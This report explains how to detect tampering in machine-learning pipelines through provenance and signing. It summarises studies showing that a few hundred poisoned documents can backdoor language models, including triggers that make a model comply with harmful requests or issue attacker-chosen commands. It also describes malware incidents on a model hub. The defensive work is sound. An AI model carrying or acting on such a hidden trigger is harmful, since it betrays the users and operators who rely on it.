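# Detecting Tampered Data, Code and Models in Machine-Learning Pipelines from Provenance and Condition

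## What a machine-learning pipeline produces, and two ways to check it

Tamper detection in machine learning means checking whether someone has corrupted the data, code or trained model that a system depends on. A machine-learning system gets most of its behaviour from examples. Its makers collect data, run a program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system handles the data well, and ship those numbers with ordinary software. An *artefact* is any input or output of this process, such as a dataset, a code package, a file of trained numbers, a settings file or a converted copy. The *pipeline* is the sequence of steps from collecting data to running the service. Corruption at one step tends to spread to later steps, because each step builds on the output of the one before.

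Evidence of tampering comes from records of where an artefact came from and what people did to it, and from the artefact itself, which anyone with a copy can examine. Both are easier to explain using a real model as an example.

### One model, from collected text to a running service

The example here is Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a chat model with about seven billion adjustable numbers. It belongs to Olmo 3, a family of language models (programs that generate text by predicting what comes next) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Makers of "open-weight" models often publish only the final trained numbers. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its release, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), also includes the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are saved states of the model at successive points in training. *Apertus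 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss family with a similarly complete release, but its models also take in images and audio, which would make the example more complicated.

The first artefacts are collections of text. Ai2 gathered documents from web crawls and academic PDFs, cleaned them to produce a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool. The artefacts also include the programs that filtered the text and removed duplicates, and the tokenizer file, which determines how text is split into tokens.

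The next step is training, in which a program runs through the text and repeatedly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Ettinger and colleagues did this in three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, training on a further 100 billion tokens with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering, and, for the 7B model, training on 50 billion more to help it handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Three more stages turn the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on sample answers. Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Every stage has its own dataset and produces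 its own checkpoint, and Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* page links to the checkpoints stage by stage.

The last checkpoint holds the full-precision weights. For Olmo 3 7B Think, a related model built on the same base model, they fill three files totaling 14.6 GB, or two bytes for each of 7.3 billion weights. Small files accompany the weights, including the chat template, a text pattern that arranges instructions, user messages and replies into the single string that the model reads. Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Think* page shows the default instruction included in that string, which describes the model as a helpful assistant built by Ai2. Changing a template can therefore alter what a model does without changing any weights.

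Many users never use the 14.6 GB version and instead run a quantised copy. *Quantisation* means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and faster but somewhat less accurate. LM Studio Community's *Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-GGUF* page offers three such copies of the Instruct model, of 4.47, 5.99 and 7.76 GB. Ai2 did not make these copies, so someone who downloads one relies on Ai2 for the training and on a third party for the conversion.

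Finally, an operator loads the file into a serving program, which answers requests over a network. The service adds its own artefacts: the operator's instructions to the model, filters on its output, and settings that decide which version of the model answers which customer. It also depends on a great deal of other people's code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the packages pulled in by a representative set of 48 open-source projects covering data collection, training and serving. The total was 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, with nearly four additional lines pulled in for every line an operator deliberately chose.

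### Three cases of tampering

*Data poisoning* means inserting or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in an image. The two often go together, since poisoned examples are one way to teach a model a backdoor. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, give the example of a face-recognition system that learns from poisoned pictures to admit an unauthorised person as a valid user. They also point out that an attacker can instead alter the training software or edit the weights of a finished model.

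For detection, what the attacker corrupts matters less than when it happens and who does it.

Suppose first that Ai2 publishes a clean model and someone changes the bytes after release. The attacker might run a mirror site, break into a download server or intercept the download on its way to the user. Because a clean original exists, a user who can compare their copy against it will notice the difference.

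An outsider can also corrupt the bytes before an honest maker releases them, by planting text on pages that the maker will crawl, or by breaking into the machines that train the model or package the code. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the early 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library that applications use to call language models. Attackers got in through a compromised component of its automated build system and published a release that stole cloud credentials and access keys from those who installed it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the legitimate build system produced the bad release, so the release could carry valid signatures.

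In the third case, the maker is the attacker. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) includes this possibility in its threat model and suggests that the maker might want to get around a regulation, plant a weakness to exploit later, or steal private information. Such a maker can also misstate what went into the model.

*Origin tampering* here means corruption by an intruder before release or by a malicious maker. The corruption enters where someone makes or first publishes the artefact, and every later copy carries it. No clean release exists to compare with, so a user who downloads the file from five different sites and finds all five copies identical still cannot tell whether it is clean.

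### Digests, signatures and the provenance graph

Comparing two 14.6 GB models byte by byte is slow and requires having both. It is faster to compare their *digests*. A *hash function* is a fixed procedure that turns an input of any length into a digest, a short output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same digest, and in practice any change to the input gives a different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. The digest of "Hello", which differs by one byte, begins 185f8db3. The rest of the two digests differ just as much, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the inputs were nearly the same.

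Some files must share a SHA-256 digest, because there are infinitely many possible files and only 2^256 possible digests. But nobody knows a feasible way to find two such files, let alone to build a corrupted model whose digest matches that of a given clean one. The 64 characters that Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-7B* page displays for one weight file of an older model can therefore identify the whole 4.92 GB file.

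For example, openhubresearch's *Provenance & attribution* page for a mirror of Olmo 3 7B Think lists digests for the three weight files. The uploader reports that all three matched those in Ai2's own repository in August 2026, and the page gives the commands so that anyone can repeat the comparison. The tokenizer file did not match. It is 3.0 MB on the mirror and 7.1 MB at Ai2 because a different software version wrote the same vocabulary and merging rules in another layout. After converting both files to a common layout, the uploader found them equal. A mismatch therefore proves that the bytes differ, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

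A matching digest is only as trustworthy as its source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the digest printed beside it. *Public-key signatures* deal with part of this problem. The maker generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one. A program combines the private key with a file's digest to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key approved exactly that digest, and nobody can feasibly forge an approval without the private key. Signing systems differ in how a user learns whose key it is. A valid signature does not show that the file is harmless. If an intruder corrupted the model before Ai2 signed it, Ai2's signature would still be valid, and a malicious maker could sign a harmful file of his own.

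Digests and signatures apply to single objects, and a *provenance graph* shows how those objects are connected. Its nodes are artefacts, and an arrow runs from one artefact to another when a processing step made the second from the first. For the example model, one path runs from crawled pages to the cleaned pool, the training mix, the base model, the three later checkpoints, the 4.47 GB quantised copy and the deployed service. Side branches join at each step, because every training stage also takes in a dataset and code. The graph has no loops, since no artefact can be its own ancestor. Stokes and colleagues note that one can follow the graph in either direction. An operator whose service misbehaves can follow it backwards to list everything that might be responsible.

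Someone who finds a bad input can follow the graph forwards to list everything that input has reached. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case where nobody had kept the graph. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to its descendants, so nobody could list them all.

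If every node in the graph carries a digest, tampering between steps can be detected. In the scheme of Stokes and colleagues, the person who trains a model first checks that the data and software still match the digests their creators signed. This check would catch a dataset altered in storage, but not tampering by an intruder inside the training run. The scheme assumes that the machines and tools it runs on are secure.

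The arrows are the weak part because a digest fixes what a node is but does not show that the arrow leading to it is true. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the difficulty depends on whether a step can be repeated exactly. If a step is deterministic, as format conversion usually is, a sceptic can repeat it and compare digests. But two training runs on the same data and machines produce different weights, so a mismatch after retraining proves nothing, and the maker's record may be the only account of how the weights were produced.

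Such records can be wrong even when nobody has attacked them. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Instruct DPO* lists its dataset as Dolci-Think-DPO-7B, whereas Ettinger and colleagues list a separate Dolci-Instruct-DPO set for the Instruct models. This may well be a clerical error. The page for the openhubresearch mirror used to label its weights as "finetuned" from Ai2's, although they were exact copies. The hosting site had derived the label automatically from a field in the uploader's description, and the uploader has since removed the field.

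### Provenance and condition

*Provenance information* is everything recorded about an artefact's source, its maker, its inputs and the steps that produced it. It helps establish where the artefact came from and whether it is the object its maker released. *Condition information* is what an examiner can learn from the artefact itself: its bytes, file structure, weights and behaviour when run. It helps establish what the artefact contains and what it does. "Condition" is this report's term. The literature uses "scanning", "inspection" or "auditing", depending on what the examiner looks at.

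A digest comparison uses both condition and provenance, because the user computes the digest from the bytes in hand and gets the expected value from a record.

How much an examiner can learn from condition depends on the artefact. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish *symbolic* artefacts, such as scripts, templates and settings, from *trained* ones, chiefly weights. People can read symbolic artefacts. On the Hugging Face page *Olmo 3 7B Instruct GGUF*, the person who made a 4-bit copy of Olmo 3 7B Instruct names the conversion program and shows a small edit to the chat template that affects how it handles tools. That statement is provenance. A suspicious user can check condition in a few minutes by extracting the template from the file and comparing it with Ai2's to see whether the disclosed edit is the only one.

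Nothing comparable works for the 4.47 GB of weights in the same file. Cesarano and Monperrus hold that nobody can infer the behaviour of trained artefacts from inspection alone. That seems right if it means that nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its weights, but too strong if it means that the weights contain no usable evidence. An examiner can still look for statistical traces of tampering, or run the model on many inputs and watch for oddities, and so arrive at a degree of suspicion.

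If bytes were changed after release, provenance is the better tool, because comparing them with the maker's signed digest takes little effort and is close to conclusive. If an intruder tampered with the artefact before release, provenance helps only when trustworthy records exist from before the break-in. Otherwise the examiner has to rely on the artefact's condition. If the maker is malicious, the maker's own records are of little use, so the examiner has to examine the artefact or find evidence that the maker could not have written alone.

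### Detection rate and false-positive rate

A check that yields suspicion will sometimes be wrong. Stokes and colleagues make this point against statistical detectors of poisoned data, which miss some attacks and raise alarms over clean data, and it is part of their case for relying on digests. Two figures describe how often a check errs:

- The *detection rate* is the share of tampered artefacts that the check flags. If it flags 90 out of 100 backdoored models, the rate is 90%.
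- The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean artefacts that it wrongly flags. If it flags 10 out of 1,000 clean models, the rate is 1%.

Neither figure means much alone. A check that flags everything, for example, has a perfect detection rate. Most statistical checks compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean models.

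The two rates also don't account for how common tampering is. If a site has 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, a check with the rates just given would flag nine of the ten and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine, and someone would have to investigate them all. The same check would be far more useful to a company choosing among five models it already has reason to distrust.

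To measure a detection rate, researchers need models they know are bad, so they usually plant the backdoors themselves. The rate then applies to backdoors of that kind, but an attacker who knows about the check can build another kind.

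## Who can tamper with an artefact, and at which step

An attacker's options depend on where in the pipeline they work. Someone who writes comments on public websites can affect a model only through the text its makers collect, whereas a contractor who runs the training machines can change the weights directly. The table below sorts attackers by position. An artefact inherits a change if it was made, in one step or several, from the artefact the attacker changed. An entry in the last two columns means a check has some chance of revealing the change, though for trained weights that chance can be small.

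| Attacker's position | What they can change | What inherits the change | Record that could reveal it | Examination that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor of training data | Text, images or labels that the maker collects | The dataset, every model trained on it and all copies of those models | A list giving the source and digest of each item | Searching the data for oddities; testing the model for backdoors |
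| Maintainer of a software dependency | Code that runs during collection, training or serving | Whatever the affected machines produce or serve | A list of exact package versions and digests; a record of which source code went into each build | Scanning the package; comparing it with the public source code |
| Outsourced trainer | Training data, training steps and weights | The checkpoint, later fine-tuned versions and conversions | A statement signed by the hardware that did the training | Testing weights and behaviour |
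| Publisher | Any file in the release and any claim about it | Every download and everything built on it | Evidence that the publisher could not have written alone | Examining files, weights and behaviour |
| Third party who quantises or repackages | Weights, chat template and settings | That copy and anything built on it | The original's digest and the exact conversion settings, so that others can repeat the step | Comparing the template and the outputs with the original's |
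| Model hub | Stored files, displayed digests, labels and download counts | Every download from that hub | The maker's signature, checked with a key from elsewhere | Comparing the files with a copy from another source |
| Holder of a stolen account | Files under the genuine name | Every download after the theft | A public log in which the real owner can spot releases they did not make | Comparing the new version with the last trusted one |
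| Holder of a look-alike account | Everything under a name that resembles the genuine one | Every download from the false page | The maker's own website, which names the real account | Scanning any program that the page tells users to run |

An early change reaches more artefacts than a late one. A poisoned web page in Olmo 3's training mix would affect the base model, the Instruct and Think models and every quantised copy. A malicious edit to LM Studio Community's 4.47 GB file would affect only the people who use that file or build on it. But an attacker who acts early has less control, since the maker may filter the page out, and later training may weaken what the model learned from it.

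Software dependencies affect both early and late steps of the pipeline. Many training jobs and serving machines start from the same base image, a prepackaged software environment, so a change to that image reaches both, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. The automated systems that build and release software also hold credentials for package registries, model registries and live servers. An intruder who takes over one of these systems, as happened to LiteLLM, may therefore gain several of the other positions in the table.

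An outsourced trainer may cheat without planting a backdoor. Spoczynski and colleagues mention contractors who shorten or skip costly steps to save money. The customer then receives a model that works roughly as expected and a training log that the contractor wrote. Attestations, which are signed statements about how someone produced an artefact, do not rule out tampering by themselves. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster can produce a backdoored checkpoint with valid attestations, because the customer has to trust whoever signs them.

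Some publishers offer a model only as a remote service, so the user has no file to examine. Spoczynski and colleagues warn that such a provider can serve a smaller model than the one it advertises. A provider can also replace the model without notice, and customers usually cannot go back to the old version. They can send the same questions every week and compare the answers, but an honest update and a dishonest substitution may look alike.

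Quantisation can make it harder to detect tampering by someone who repackages a model. Even an honest conversion rewrites the weights, so the original's digest cannot confirm the result. It also changes the model's behaviour slightly, so a small difference in the answers does not look suspicious. Cesarano and Monperrus add that the converted file usually keeps the original's name. However, they list quantisation as a step that can be repeated exactly, so a user who knows the conversion program, its version and its settings can check the copy by repeating the conversion.

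### How few documents it takes to plant a backdoor

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to contribute training data, so it matters how much poisoned data an attack needs. Researchers used to state the amount as a share of the dataset, often 0.1%. For a training mix of 6 trillion tokens, that would be 6 billion poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this share. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

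The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier work had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

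The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise writes normally. They had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The text was visibly degraded when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not take hold in any model.

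The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German. They found it again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor's success.

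Random sampling is a poor way to find a small number of poisoned documents. If a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of a million has a nearly 80% chance of containing none of them.

Souly and colleagues did not, however, test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching one. Anthropic's own account of the study says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish in a mid-sized model does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data. The study's 7-billion-weight model was also trained on only about 140 billion tokens, whereas Ai2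 pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion, roughly 40 times as many. Souly and colleagues tested at most double their standard ratio of clean text to model size, and only for the two smallest models.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. The researchers inserted text into stored copies of crawled pages, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through the cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, Ai2's pretraining dataset. About 3.4% of pages carried comments, text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, for an overall success rate of about 0.13% per page. Ai2 built the filters to raise the quality of its text, but they also remove most of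 the planted comments. An attacker can compensate by trying more pages. At 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the dataset would take roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider it feasible with automated commenting.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, kept all later training clean, and tested whether a harmful behaviour survived. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights to operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made the models issue a command chosen by the attacker. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the finished 4-billion-weight model issued that command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. It almost never did so without a trigger. Its scores on standard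 tests matched those of a clean model, so routine quality testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

Those results took about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues then reduced the number to 2,500, using the less effective trigger, and the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts. The exact figure means little, because it came from a single training run and a run with more poison had scored only 0.8%. The 2,500 documents contained roughly half a million tokens of poison, about as many as the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. That amount reliably produced gibberish in a freshly pretrained model but only occasionally produced a harmful action in a model that had since been trained on clean data. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ, but it is a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every kind of backdoor.

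The follow-up studies disagree about model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues, who used poisoned data to make models favour one company over a rival, found the opposite. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. This may be because the studies planted different kinds of behaviour. Ordinary chat training could well overwrite a general preference, but it offers few chances to correct a response to one particular trigger. Neither study tested models with more than 4 billion weights, so the trend for the largest models is unknown.

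Poisoning a large share of the training data is easier to notice. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do and measured how a model's ability to predict clean text declines as the poisoned share *ε* grows. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law, *Cε^a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Ordinary quality scores can therefore show the damage when an attacker tries to make a model worse across the board.

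Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. This is true only if the defender has kept the data, since someone who downloads a model without its training set can inspect only the model.

### What VAMP and Atlas take on trust

A threat model specifies which parties a security system guards against and which it relies on. Two published systems divide these parties differently. VAMP, which Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2021, attaches a signed manifest (a list of digests and metadata) to each dataset, program and model. Atlas, the 2025 framework from Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel, collects signed records of each processing step.

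Stokes and colleagues treat anything passed between organisations as exposed to tampering. Datasets circulate in many copies, usually identified by a digest on a website at most. Developers fork open-source code so often that the legitimate version can be hard to find, and strangers update packages. But VAMP relies on every computer's operating system, the software tools, the manifest database, the public ledger that stores evidence of the manifests, the hash functions, and the certificate authorities, which vouch that a public key belongs to a particular name. Stokes and colleagues call these assumptions reasonable because VAMP's builders make security their main concern.

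That defence works better for the VAMP service than for the people who use it. A university laboratory would sign a dataset on ordinary computers, where an intruder could alter the data before anyone computes the digest.

Atlas places less trust in the participants. It treats the producers of artefacts, the hubs that distribute them and the companies that rent out training machines as untrusted, and it allows for collusion among them. For example, a hub might knowingly accept a corrupted model from a dishonest trainer, or a producer might leave an awkward dataset off the list of inputs. Spoczynski and colleagues define the attacker's aim as getting a trusted service to sign a tampered artefact.

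Atlas still assumes that some parties are honest: the *transparency services*, which store the reference values for checking artefacts; the *verifiers*, who compare the records with what they expected to find; and the model's users. It also assumes that participating organisations protect their signing keys and that the *trusted execution environment* works as designed. This environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

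Atlas's most vulnerable assumption is that the hardware can be trusted. Atlas treats the training provider as a possible attacker, yet the processor meant to expose a dishonest provider is in that provider's own building. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude from their threat model both physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Atlas can therefore catch a provider who swaps a dataset or skips a step in software, but may not catch one who physically tampers with the machine.

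VAMP deals mainly with hubs and repackagers who alter an artefact after its maker has signed it. Atlas extends the protection to outsourced trainers and, in part, to dishonest publishers. Neither does much about people who contribute poisoned training data. If an honest maker collects 250 poisoned pages, the manifest and the hardware attestation will both correctly record that the dataset went into the model. Stolen keys are also largely outside both threat models, since VAMP assumes the whole signing environment is secure and Atlas assumes keys are managed well.

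### The false Privacy Filter

An attacker can publish malicious code from a look-alike account without stealing a key. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, as openai/privacy-filter on Hugging Face, the main distribution site for such models. Soon afterwards a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared there. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found malicious code in it on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which disabled access to the repository (HiddenLayer, 2026, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*; The Hacker News, 2026).

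The attacker copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, and put it under a false name with malicious files added. The instructions differed only in telling users to run a start-up script. The script first ran decoy code that looked like a model loading. It then fetched further commands from a public website, and on Windows machines these installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer reports no change to OpenAI's genuine repository.

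A digest check would not have helped a user who had landed on the wrong page, since the attacker could have published matching digests there and signed them. The user needed to know from another source which account belonged to OpenAI. VAMP and Atlas would face the same difficulty, because a valid signature from Open-OSS would alert only a person or program that expected one from OpenAI.

Even a digest from a trusted source would have covered only part of this attack. The script fetched its commands when it ran, so the attacker could change what it did without changing the repository's files or their digests. Reading the script was more informative, because it showed three steps that an ordinary model loader has no reason to take: turning off the check that protects secure connections, decoding a disguised web address, and passing whatever it received to the operating system as a command.

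The repository's popularity was also an unreliable guide to its safety. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, figures that HiddenLayer considers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names matching one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The number of real victims is unknown.

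HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names, the file format of the quantised Olmo copies, so the account's owner was posing as the kind of volunteer who already supplies many users with converted models.

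## Hashes, manifests and signatures

To sign a model, its maker computes digests of the files, lists them in a manifest, signs the manifest and usually records the signature in a public log. Before loading the model, a user recomputes the digests and compares them with the signed list. This can reveal any change made to the listed files after signing, but not what happened to them before.

### Digests and manifests

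Olmo 3 7B Think comes as a directory with three weight files, a tokenizer file, settings and a chat template. If Ai2 signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases, and every signature would still be valid. A single signature over a complete list of the files and their digests prevents this.

VAMP, the 2021 system from Microsoft, relies on such a list. Its manifest holds an identifier for the object, the address of a master copy, a description of the encoding and one or more digests. It can also name the manifests of any source objects, so a fine-tuned model's manifest can point back to the base model and the training data. Stokes and colleagues let makers put the manifest inside the object's file or in a separate one. An existing dataset often needs a separate manifest, because extra text in the data file would break the programs that read it.

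VAMP can tie a manifest to its object in three ways. One is a *static* binding, a single digest over the whole object, which suits code, models and small datasets. With a large file, the user has to read all of it before learning whether the digest matches, and a mismatch does not show where the change is.

A *fixed-length chunk* binding divides the file into pieces of equal size and lists their digests in order. A program can check the pieces in parallel, or one by one as they arrive over a network, and a mismatch shows which piece changed.

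Equal-sized pieces are a poor fit for training programs, which read data in small groups of examples called minibatches. In a text file, 64 examples can take up any number of bytes, so VAMP's *box-based* binding allows pieces of different lengths. Each piece can then match one minibatch, and the program can recheck it every time it comes up in training. However, developers often try several minibatch sizes, and each size needs its own set of digests.

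A *Merkle tree* condenses a long list of chunk digests into one digest. A program hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one remains. If it divided Olmo 3 7B Think's 14.6 GB of weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, it would start with about 1.8 million digests and reach a single digest after 21 rounds. If one block changed, the program would recompute only that block's digest and the 21 above it. The top digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so the maker and the user have to agree on the method.

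### The OpenSSF format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes the current standard for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Version 1.0 dates from April 2025. OMS stores the signature in a separate file that accompanies the model. This file lists every file in the release with its digest, and one signature covers the whole list, which can include weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets.

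The signature file has three layers. The innermost is a statement that lists the files and their digests. The next is an envelope that adds the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that this avoids having separate files for the manifest and the signature. The outermost is a bundle that adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate or a public key.

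According to OpenSSF, OMS lets a maker sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore (an open-source signing service), and the hashing method and file format are the same for all three. The package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a version of the software that implements the standard, also lists support for keys kept in special hardware.

### Keyless signing and the transparency log

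A maker with an ordinary key pair has to guard the private key for as long as users trust it, because anyone who steals it can sign files in the maker's name. Sigstore avoids this long-term burden with *keyless* signing, which still uses keys but discards them almost immediately.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how to sign a manifest with Sigstore. The signer, which can be a person or an automated build system, logs in through OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets one service confirm a user's identity to another. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. The signing software signs the manifest with the matching private key, and Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature.

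The certificate has usually expired by the time a user checks the signature, but the log entry shows that it was valid at the time of signing. Stokes and colleagues give a similar reason for VAMP's public ledger. A signature alone depends on the signer's clock, which an attacker could set to any date, whereas the ledger preserves the order in which makers published their objects.

The log also helps makers discover misuse. An intruder who signs a malicious release in Ai2's name has to leave a public entry, because users' software would reject a signature missing from the log. Ai2 could search the log for signatures it did not make, but someone has to do this, and users may load the bad release before anyone notices.

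Keyless signing depends on the security of the maker's account. An intruder who takes over that account, or the build system that signs for the maker, can obtain a genuine certificate. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM's build system were in a position to do this.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out another gap in the log, which records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. If a maker uploads one signed package to two sites, both copies carry the same signature. This is convenient for anyone using an honest mirror, but a company that accepts files only from its own internal site cannot enforce that rule by checking signatures.

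### Verification at load time

To verify a model, the user's software recomputes each file's digest, compares it with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It should also reject any file the manifest does not list, since the program that runs the model might load it.

The user also has to specify whose signature to accept. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected identity and the login provider used to verify it. Without these two values, a signature from any Sigstore user would pass, including one from the owner of the false Privacy Filter page.

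A missing signature must count as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature as easily as replace the model. If the software only warns and continues, it will load the replaced model. Kliukovkin (2026) makes this argument in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, which proposes a strict mode for KServe, an open-source system that runs models on clusters of machines. In this mode, KServe refuses to start the model after any error, even a crash of the checking program. The same attacker can then keep the service from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm.

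Even a strict check can accept the wrong model, because an attacker can substitute an older release that the maker signed before fixing a flaw, or a different model by the same maker. Kliukovkin proposes requiring a particular model name and, where possible, a particular version, in addition to a particular signer. The proposal leaves open how to make sure that a user gets the newest version.

### What hashing costs

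The time needed to read and hash large files is an obvious reason not to verify them. Kliukovkin measured it in July 2026, using test files the size of models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights at two bytes per weight. The times are medians:

| Size | Download only | SHA-256 during the download | SHA-256 after the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

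Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, because one processor core can hash data much faster than the test machine could fetch and store it. Hashing afterwards added 53.4% for the larger model, because the machine had 32 GB of memory and so had to read all 140 GB from disk again.

The first of these results depends on slow storage. The test machine's disk handled at most 125 MiB per second, and on a much faster one hashing might add noticeable time to the download. Kliukovkin also did not measure the signature check, which may involve contacting Sigstore's servers but does not take longer for larger models.

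A check during download cannot detect later changes to the stored copy. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue for checking a model every time it is loaded, and cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. Repeated checks make hashing speed more important. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and some systems load the weights from storage straight into GPU memory, so hashing them on the main processor would require an extra transfer.

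Sentry therefore computes the digests on the GPU. Thousands of small computations each hash one block of weights, and a Merkle tree combines the results. The best of its designs was 11 to 269 times faster than the standard method on a CPU, with the highest figure for SHA-3, a newer hash function. The gain was smaller with SHA-256, at 1.1 to 30 times across all designs and models on the main test GPU, because CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Part of the gain probably comes from the tree, which allows many blocks to be hashed at once, while the standard method hashes the file in sequence. Sentry supports only NVIDIA GPUs. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, so the tests do not show how Sentry performs on a model the size of Olmo 3 7B.

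Datasets present another difficulty, because training programs shuffle the examples and often mix several sources. For these, Sentry uses a *lattice hash*, which adds up the digests of the individual examples:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here *h* is an ordinary hash function whose output the program treats as a row of small numbers. The program adds the rows position by position and discards anything above *q*. The order of the examples doesn't affect the sum, so the program can keep a running total for each source while it trains. In tests with batches of 32 examples, checking took 13% of the data-loading time for a set of images and 5% for a set of texts, compared with 41% and 76% on the main processor. However, the total is complete only after the last batch, so the signature check can reveal that someone altered the data only after the model has trained on it once.

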